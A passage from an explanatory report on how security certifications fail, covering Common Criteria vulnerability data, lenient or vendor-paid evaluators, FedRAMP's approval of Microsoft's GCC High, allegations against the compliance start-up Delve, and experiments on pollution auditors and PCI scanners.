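Two of the researchers independently checked the matches for 100 certificates, and 89% of the matches were correct. This figure, the precision, does not measure how many matches the program missed. The program found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13%.

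Eighty-eight active certificates (5.4%) and 274 archived ones (7.4%) had at least one known vulnerability. Together, these 362 make up 7% of all certificates, but 53% of those with a product record. As a failure rate, 7% is too low because it includes products without a record as if they were flawless. The 53% figure is probably too high because a product often gets a record only when somebody reports a flaw in it.

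Smartcards and similar chips account for about a third of all certificates but are almost absent from the database, because their makers mainly report flaws elsewhere. The program found two vulnerabilities in these chips, ROCA and the flaw in Google's Titan token, across 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues therefore left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis. EUCLEAK was already in certified chips at the time, but nobody had disclosed it yet.

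Outsiders also examine popular products more closely, so an obscure product may have a clean record because nobody has looked for flaws in it. However, the program counts flaws anywhere in a product, because it cannot reliably identify from the documents which parts the laboratory examined. Some of the 362 products may have had flaws only outside the scope of their evaluation.

### Before and after certification

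About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date and 41% before it. Vendors may have patched some of the 41% before certification without changing the main version number, and the public documents do not list such patches, so the figure is not proof of negligence. At least one vendor, however, took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued.

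Searching for known flaws is a standard part of an evaluation, but Patel points out that evaluators search by component name. If the vendor has not disclosed that a device contains an outdated encryption library, the evaluator will not look up that library's flaws. In May 2025, the American scheme changed its rules on which known vulnerabilities keep a product off its approved list and which search terms are mandatory, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*.

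Buffer overflows were the most common flaw in certified products, followed by failure to check input and leaks of sensitive information. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the top 15 for certified products. This suggests that certification does not eliminate any common type of error. Certified products could still have fewer errors than other software, because removing half the errors of every type would leave the proportions unchanged.

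Withdrawn certificates are also a poor measure of failure. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two of them were for products with a known vulnerability.

### Do higher assurance levels help?

Janovsky and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how products' assurance levels relate to their vulnerabilities. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same products. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which could easily be chance.

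A correlation of −0.28 means that, of two products with different assurance levels, the higher-level one would have the less severe flaws about 59% of the time, assuming both measures roughly follow a bell curve. With a correlation of −0.02, it would have them 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the level made no difference. The study calls correlations of this size with severity strong, which somewhat overstates them. They are based on at most 362 products, because a product with no known flaws has no average severity.

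The researchers repeated the calculation for the separate requirements that make up a level. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Tracking of versions and files | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

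Deeper examinations may catch the worst flaws, but the figures may have other explanations. Developers who seek high levels may be more careful, and their products may be simpler or less exposed to the internet. The levels also bundle requirements. A product that undergoes a demanding vulnerability analysis usually has strict version tracking too, so the correlations cannot show which requirement matters.

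Vendors with stronger commitments on handling reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities. The study tested only for negative correlations, so this is not one of its findings. It would make sense, though, because a company that handles reports properly probably publishes more of them, so a low count can reflect limited disclosure rather than a secure product.

### After a flaw becomes public

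A vendor can get minor changes to a certified product approved through a maintenance update, without a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability. In one, the vendor had changed the manual to make sure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off. Several rested on the argument that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but the reasons were given only in a confidential report, so outsiders cannot check them.

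Few vendors update their certificates after someone finds a flaw in the product. sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis* reports that only about 40 certificates had both a known vulnerability and a maintenance update. Vendors may well have patched the other products without updating the certificates.

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) observed in *Chain of trust* that some vendors narrowed the scope of the certificate after a vulnerability was found instead of fixing the flaw. The researchers give no count, and accept that this can be justified when a component cannot be updated. The product is no safer afterwards, even if the new certificate is accurate.

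Vendors can also leave a central feature out of the evaluation from the start. A Norwegian certificate for a network camera assumes that the camera's network connection can be trusted. According to the certification report, attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the local network. A buyer who connects the camera to an ordinary office network can't rely on that assumption.

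### One flaw, many certificates

*Chain of trust* mainly studies how certificates refer to one another. A company that builds a passport on a certified chip can cite the chip's certificate instead of having the chip evaluated again. The researchers collected 2,712 references among 5,394 certified products. They labelled 400 by hand and trained a program to classify the rest as references to a component or to an earlier version.

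About 62% of smartcard products used another certified product as a component or shared parts with one, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. 77 other certified products depended directly or indirectly on the most heavily used component, an Infineon chip with the library vulnerable to ROCA. In November 2023, 23% of all active smartcard certificates depended on ten chips. In slides from March 2026, Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda, two of the researchers, put the share at 16%. They estimate that a serious flaw in a widely used component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on that component. The most widely used components also tended to have higher assurance levels.

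Certificates are therefore not independent evidence, and the number of failures depends on how the researcher counts shared parts. The sec-certs program linked ROCA directly to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to those 16, so ROCA could count as one failure, 16, or up to 135.

The German and Dutch schemes try to limit this risk by requiring old components to be re-evaluated every 18 months. In the study, 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates and 23% of German ones broke this rule, although some re-evaluations may not have been published. Fourteen products were certified with a component whose own certificate had already been archived.

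A 2025 follow-up, listed in sec-certs' *Research*, covers almost six thousand certificates and again finds that at least a tenth of all certified products rely on just a dozen components. According to sec-certs' *Data*, the collection had grown to 6,788 certificates by August 2026. In June 2026, *Data* listed only 36 certificates for the European Union's new certification scheme, too few for useful statistics.

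### Website seals and who applies for them

None of these figures compares certified products with similar uncertified ones, so they cannot show whether certified products are safer. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) makes such a comparison for websites. In the 2000s many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, which certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman compared sites with and without these seals among about half a million of the most visited websites. He judged how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

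| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They still did worse when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

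Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If an examiner can't tell good applicants from bad ones, the bad ones may be more eager to apply. A site that sends junk mail has more need of a seal to reassure visitors than a well-known honest shop, which can sell without one. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who noticed the seal should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

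TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. BBBOnLine checked those practices in more detail and required a satisfactory record on complaints. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, but none of Edelman's regressions shows a statistically significant difference. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals before it closed the programme to new applicants.

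Edelman suggests that people are slow to learn to ignore an uninformative seal, so dishonest sites can profit for years from the reputation that earlier members built. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.3% of members in January 2001 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are approximate, because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour.

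TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. It also pointed out that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out no longer held the seal, which Edelman (2006) conceded.

SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still correctly hold TRUSTe's seal. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

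A Common Criteria certificate takes far more money and work than a website seal, so careless vendors cannot get one as easily. Certified vendors may even be more careful than average if mostly large companies with good security teams can afford to apply. Either way, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified products would mix the effect of the examination with differences between companies that apply and those that don't.

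### Flaws fixed before certification

The vulnerability database also leaves out the flaws that laboratories catch. Suppose one laboratory examines 100 products that each have a serious flaw and catches 90 of the flaws. Another examines 100 products, only ten of which have a serious flaw, and catches none. Both laboratories pass ten flawed products, although the first did far more good.

Patel mentions devices that accept an outdated protocol they are supposed to refuse. When a laboratory test reveals this, the vendor has to fix the product or withdraw the claim. Patel adds that the search for known vulnerabilities reliably catches flaws inherited from other companies' software if the evaluator has a complete list of components.

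NIST has published some totals for FIPS 140, the programme for cryptographic modules. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that about half of the modules submitted had security flaws. NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* (2011) puts the share at 61% and says the flaws were all corrected during testing. NIST's *CAVP handout* gives only 8% for the separate tests of encryption algorithms. Most of the faults were apparently outside the algorithms, in parts of the module such as key handling.

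NIST concluded from the 61% that, without the programme, federal buyers would more often than not have ended up with faulty cryptography. The figure doesn't quite support that, because vendors might have found some of the flaws themselves, and some vendors may have prepared less carefully because they knew a laboratory would check. NIST was also judging its own programme, and did not explain how serious a fault had to be to count. Even so, the figure is evidence that laboratories find many faults that never appear in a public database. Common Criteria schemes could collect similar totals from their laboratories without naming any product.

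## Evaluators chosen and paid by the company they examine

The laboratories that found faults in about half of NIST's cryptographic modules worked for the modules' manufacturers. Most of the evaluators in this history, including the voting-machine laboratories and Target's card-security assessor, also worked for the companies whose products or systems they examined.

Early evaluators worked for insurers or the government rather than the companies whose products they examined. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested fire doors and extinguishers for insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware advised the US Defense Department that experts acting for the responsible authority should inspect any computer that handled classified material. The NSA later did this work under rules known as the Orange Book. Its evaluations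 often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. European governments instead let commercial laboratories do most evaluations at the vendor's expense, and the Common Criteria adopted this model.

### Why a lenient laboratory can win

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity has at least as much to do with perverse incentives as with technology. He and Fuloria later applied this idea to certificates in *Certification and Evaluation*, which starts from George Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

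A hypothetical town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. Few owners of good cars will sell at that price, so most of the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. An inspection that buyers trust would solve this problem, which is why most certification schemes exist.

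Buyers can't judge how strict an inspection was, because strict and lenient laboratories award the same certificate. A vendor therefore gains little by paying for a strict laboratory. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, expect vendors to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

Suppose 100 products need a certificate and 50 of them have a serious flaw. A strict laboratory would catch 40 of the flaws, a lenient one would catch 10, and vendors fix whatever the laboratory finds. Then 10 flawed products reach the market if the strict laboratory examines all the products, and 40 do if the lenient one examines them. If vendors can choose, and those with flawed products suspect as much and go to the lenient laboratory, 40 flawed products reach the market, the same number as if the strict laboratory did not exist.

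Even the many vendors that don't know about the flaws in their products can compare laboratories' prices and delivery dates, so a strict laboratory may have to relax its standards or lose customers. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to English school-leaving exams, which competing companies sell to schools. Schools enter their pupils for the exams they think are easiest, and by 2007 the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem.

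### Signs of shopping

In the university lecture slides *Economics*, Moore calls a vendor's search for a lenient examiner "test-shopping". A vendor can also look for a laboratory abroad, because countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates.

Anderson and Fuloria describe a case from the late 1990s, when European governments were negotiating standards for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals were insecure. The French responded by writing a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and having an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain gave way rather than challenge the work of a laboratory it had licensed itself.

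In Iceland, the promoters of a national medical database chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate their Security Target. The document covered standard protections such as passwords and audit logs, but left out the harder problem of stopping authorised users from working out private facts about individuals by combining the answers to several queries.

Murdoch and colleagues add that laboratories with high standards complain that those standards lose them business. This is the most direct sign of a race to the bottom, though a laboratory that has lost customers has an obvious reason to blame its high standards.

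Vendors can also make an examination easier by influencing what the laboratory has to test. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not cover "bumping", in which a burglar taps a specially cut key with a soft hammer until the pins jump out of the way. Anderson and Fuloria say that vendors had in effect written these standards and chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily.

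IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS 140. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the banking software that ran on top. That software would release a bank's keys only after encrypting them with another full-length key, which consisted of two 56-bit halves. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an insider could get round this rule:

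1. Ask the device to generate two separate 56-bit keys, which it also supported for compatibility with older equipment.
2. Find both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them to make a full-length key. The software allowed this because it did not bind the two halves of a key together.
4. Export the bank's keys encrypted with the new key, and decrypt them.

Trying every possible full-length key would take up to 2^112 attempts, while finding the two halves separately takes at most 2 × 2^56, or 2^57. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate left out the banking software.

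These examples show that vendors can shop around for a laboratory and that some have done so. Neither Cambridge paper measures how often vendors change laboratories, or whether those that do tend to choose a more lenient one.

### What keeps laboratories strict

Laboratories need a licence, which a government can revoke. Neither paper identifies a Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws researchers later found in the products it had passed. The tachograph case suggests that a government casts doubt on its own scheme when it disciplines a laboratory. Authorities do occasionally act, as the US election agency did when it barred Ciber from approving new voting machines.

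The scheme's own review of the laboratory's report is a second safeguard, but no government body reviewed the evaluation of Britain's PIN terminals.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard. A laboratory has reason to protect its name if buyers know which products it passed. But when an industry keeps its evaluation reports secret, as the British banks did, outsiders may not learn which laboratory did the work.

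Buyers who would bear the losses themselves can put more pressure on evaluators. Anderson and Fuloria are more hopeful about the control systems used in power stations and factories, because plant owners pay for sabotage, know their equipment well and buy enough to make demands. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one company's security tests in its requirements for suppliers. (ABB, which makes such equipment, funded Fuloria's research.)

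Few people want to return to the Orange Book's delays, and Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to move to commercial laboratories. Their narrower suggestion is that manufacturers should perhaps not be completely free to choose the laboratory and the type and level of certification when someone other than the system's owner, such as a bank customer in a dispute, has to rely on the certificate.

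### Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. A cloud company hires and pays private assessors to examine its service, and FedRAMP's staff review the results. In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP had handled Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

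When Microsoft's GCC High reached FedRAMP in April 2020, an outside assessor had evaluated it, and the Justice Department had reviewed and adopted it. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and how Microsoft encrypted it on the way. Microsoft replied that this was too challenging for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with one, the email platform Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

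Microsoft's own assessors had the same trouble, according to one former reviewer. In 2020, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. This arrangement gave the government information it might never have had otherwise, but it also suggests that FedRAMP did not expect assessors to be candid in reports their clients paid for.

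Kratos disputes this account and stands by its assessment. It "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. It does not consider its discussions with FedRAMP back-channelling. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it was unaware of any back channel. The claim about the assessors therefore has only one source, who is unnamed. The claim that FedRAMP's own staff lacked the information is much better supported, because it also appears in emails and minutes from the time.

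In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process after 480 hours of review and 18 detailed technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. The department's chief information officer, who had approved GCC High herself, sided with him.

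A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would have affected several agencies already using the product.

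FedRAMP's rules had helped create this problem. Agencies could use a service while it was under review, so each year of delay made it harder to reject the service. FedRAMP attached a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks, but many agencies lack the staff to investigate them.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions attached to the authorisation. Bergin blamed FedRAMP for not having a standard for the diagrams, and said something would always be missing without one. He also argued that if FedRAMP approves the assessors and then rejects their answers, it should take the matter up with them, not Microsoft. FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective action plan, and the firm could eventually lose its accreditation as a result. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors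 more training. If FedRAMP had accepted the assessors' findings, as Bergin wanted, the programme would have lost its main protection against a lenient assessor.

FedRAMP's authorisation of GCC High is an example of a certificate issued without the supporting evidence. Because diagrams were missing, the reviewers could not tell whether encryption was in place. ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole officials' emails from GCC, a separate, cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had also authorised.

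Vendor payment explains only part of what happened. Amazon and Google went through the same programme, and the reviewers say both companies supplied the diagrams. FedRAMP's staff did not work for Microsoft, and they noticed what was missing. They approved the product anyway because the government already depended on it.

Since then the programme has shrunk to about two dozen staff. Its yearly budget of $10 million is the lowest in a decade, yet it reports record numbers of authorisations. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. It denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and says that assessors should report such problems as formal findings. As government review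 shrinks, agencies depend more on the assessors, and on companies telling them the truth. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, whom it accuses of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which is not charged, says it reported the matter to the government.

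### Delve's draft reports

The central facts in the case of Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, are still disputed. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It promises to do this in days instead of months. Its customers can bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network.

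In late December 2025 an email warned hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had exposed links to draft reports but denied the email's claim that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous author who said they worked for one of those customers published an analysis of the drafts. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

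The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about scanning devices appears in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appears in 492. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* calls 493 reports "near-identical" on this basis, but a shared sentence does not prove that. DeepDelver has better evidence that the reports were nearly the same. According to DeepDelver's analysis, customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key roles, and the rest came from a template. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and verdict before the customer had filled in its parts.

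All 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of time, state that the auditor could not test certain controls because there had been no security incidents, significant changes in key staff or departing customers to trigger them. The same word is missing from the sentence about incidents in every report.

Suppose each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without a significant change in key staff, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 would do so is

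0.95^259 = 0.0000017

or less than two in a million. Even at 99% per company, it would be only about 7%. It is therefore very unlikely that auditors arrived at these statements by examining each company.

But the leaked files were drafts. In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that auditors test the controls after the draft stage and only then issue a final report. The two sides disagree on several points:

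| Point | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw the evidence | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions |
| Identical wording | Delve copied it from its own master template | Companies share standard controls, and auditors supply the templates |
| Pre-filled board minutes and forms | Fabricated evidence | Starting points for customers to revise |
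| Audit firms | "Certification mills" that sign whatever they receive | Independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use |

Delve's explanation can account for identical descriptions of controls, since many small companies run on the same cloud services, but it does not explain why a draft would state, before anyone had checked, that a company had no staff changes. To find out whether auditors corrected such statements, investigators would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and look for working papers that record actual tests.

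DeepDelver's account of being a customer is also evidence about the market, if it is accurate. Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 report from $15,000 to $6,000, and included an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test, once the customer mentioned a competitor. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it did not have time to rewrite them. Some large buyers never opened the report and just ticked a box, but others asked for proof, and the company lost several deals because it had none. The buyers who never opened the report did not reward a better audit, as the theory predicts.

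Delve published its denial on 20 March. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to TechInformed. On 3 April the founders called the reports about Delve a "coordinated smear campaign" based partly on fabricated claims, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik also wrote that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and Delve said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards (TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*). None of this amounts to an admission that Delve had faked compliance reports. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve.

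WeMoral reports that a class action followed the allegations against Delve. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a compliance vendor's hostile account, describes *Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed in a California federal court on 1 April 2026. The suit accuses Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, of lacking basic security, and the article blames Mercor's trust in fraudulent audits. A complaint is only one side's allegation, and the public case against Delve rests on the leaked drafts and customers' accounts, not on a court's findings.

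If the allegations are true, Delve's customers may suffer too. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could be held liable themselves.

### The malware in LiteLLM

Delve was already under suspicion when attackers compromised LiteLLM, software made by one of its customers. LiteLLM gives programmers a common way to use hundreds of AI models, and people download it as often as 3.4 million times a day, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026). LiteLLM's maker advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

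On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool the company used to scan its own code for security problems. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also traces the attack to Trivy and adds that the malware sent users' secrets to the attackers.

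A sound audit would probably not have prevented this. SOC 2 auditors do not normally inspect every outside tool used to build a company's software, and they would ordinarily count running a security scanner in the company's favour. A strict auditor might have asked whether LiteLLM checked new versions of such tools before using them, or whether a scanner could reach the credentials for publishing software. These questions could have made the attack harder if LiteLLM had acted on the answers, but an auditor would have asked them only if the controls in the report covered these points.

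Neither LiteLLM nor OSV traces the malware to a control that an auditor had falsely passed. The incident is therefore poor evidence for the allegations against Delve, although it drew attention to them. It does show that customers could infer little from the certificates, even if the audits were honest. LiteLLM said on 30 March that it would seek both certifications again. In its account of a public meeting about the incident, LiteLLM (2026) reports that it checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed them.

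### What leaked files can show

Someone who breaks a certified chip proves that the evaluators missed a flaw, but usually can't tell whether the evaluators looked for it. Internal records can show this. FedRAMP's files on GCC High show what the reviewers requested, what they did not receive and why the programme approved the product anyway. An attack on the product could not have revealed any of this, and a failed attack might have suggested that the review had been thorough.

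Leaked files also heavily over-represent scandals, because officials seldom send reporters the records of careful reviews that went well. There is a little broader evidence on FedRAMP. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found around 2020 that agencies' reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor, and ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had authorised many of these services although details were missing. GCC High was evidently not the only service authorised with gaps in its file. To estimate how common such gaps are, an inspector would need to sample completed files at random, including files on products that have never been in the news.

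## Experiments that tested the auditors

The files on GCC High cannot show whether Microsoft's assessors would have written different reports if the government had hired them. That would take an experiment like the one economists ran with auditors who measure factory pollution. Security researchers have instead tested examiners by planting flaws and counting how many the examiners find.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

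Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files a false report. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the required sampling cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

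Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
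2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

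Near the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise re-checks in both groups. These figures, worked out from the published results, compare their readings with the auditors' readings at the same plants:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
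| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Gap as a share of readings over the limit | 65% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Under the old system, auditors had in effect concealed about two violations out of three.

For dust in chimney gases, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings can fall on different sides of the limit, but that does not explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below it.

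Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the difference in averages, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

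### The same firms under two systems

The researchers chose the plants at random, so those in the reformed group were probably not much cleaner or more honestly run than the others at the start. Audit firms volunteered for the reformed system, so it may have attracted better auditors. But in the second year 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's readings under one system with its readings under the other. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed group. Each firm had the same expertise in both groups, and the plants in the reformed group were if anything cleaner, so the difference must come from the incentives.

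The trial cannot separate the effects of the four reforms, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Two results hint at the effects of individual reforms. Reported pollution in that group jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked also seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system. The researchers think the reforms depended on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still report falsely if nobody checked the work, and plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if checks were the only reform.

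The trial is strong evidence that auditors' working conditions change what they report, but weaker evidence that the corruption comes from being paid by the company they examine. It gives no reason to expect an 81% improvement from a certification scheme that took over paying the laboratories but never re-checked their work.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Most small online shops are checked for PCI DSS compliance only through quarterly scans and a questionnaire, without an on-site audit. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building a shop website with 35 flaws. Six of these, such as storing passwords in readable form, are invisible from outside. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and merchants must fix 26 of those under the rules before the site can pass.

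The researchers obtained scans from six companies, four of which were on the PCI Council's approved list. They fixed only what each company required and had the site rescanned until it passed. They kept the companies anonymous because some contracts forbade publishing test results.

| Scanner | Price | Approved | Found, of 29 | Missed | Flaws left when the site passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 28% | 7 |
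| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 41% | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 45% | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 45% | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 76% | 25 |

All six scanners passed a site that still had serious flaws. A higher price did not reliably mean better results. Scanner 4, which runs on Scanner 1's system, gave the same results for a sixth of the price.

The company had found some of the remaining flaws and let them through. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure, but four passed the site anyway. Better incentives might fix that, but they would probably do less for SQL injection, the type of flaw that let intruders into Heartland's network. The researchers had planted it in two login forms, and none of the six scanners found either, although each sent between about 24,000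 and 147,000 requests, according to the server's logs. Scanner 2 did report an SQL injection, but in a harmless feature for changing the currency. The researchers then tried four general-purpose website scanners, and one of them found one of the two planted flaws.

### Why plant flaws?

A researcher who plants flaws can calculate a miss rate because the total is known, which is not true of a breach report. If the researcher plants 29 flaws and a scanner finds 17, the scanner has missed 12, or 41%.

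That percentage depends on which flaws are on the list, gives rare and common flaws equal weight, and comes from a single website. Scanning companies could also learn to pass a fixed test. The PCI Council, which also uses planted flaws when it approves scanning companies, told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its tests to prevent this. The four approved companies had passed the Council's test but did badly on one they had not seen.

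The researchers also ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that merchants must repair under the rules. Much of that figure comes from the 63% of sites that loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them, a flaw of medium severity. Only 5% exposed their database, and none of those used the default password. The 86% is not the rate at which scanners miss flaws, because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, and a site can change after it passes.

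### Flaws that remain under perfect compliance

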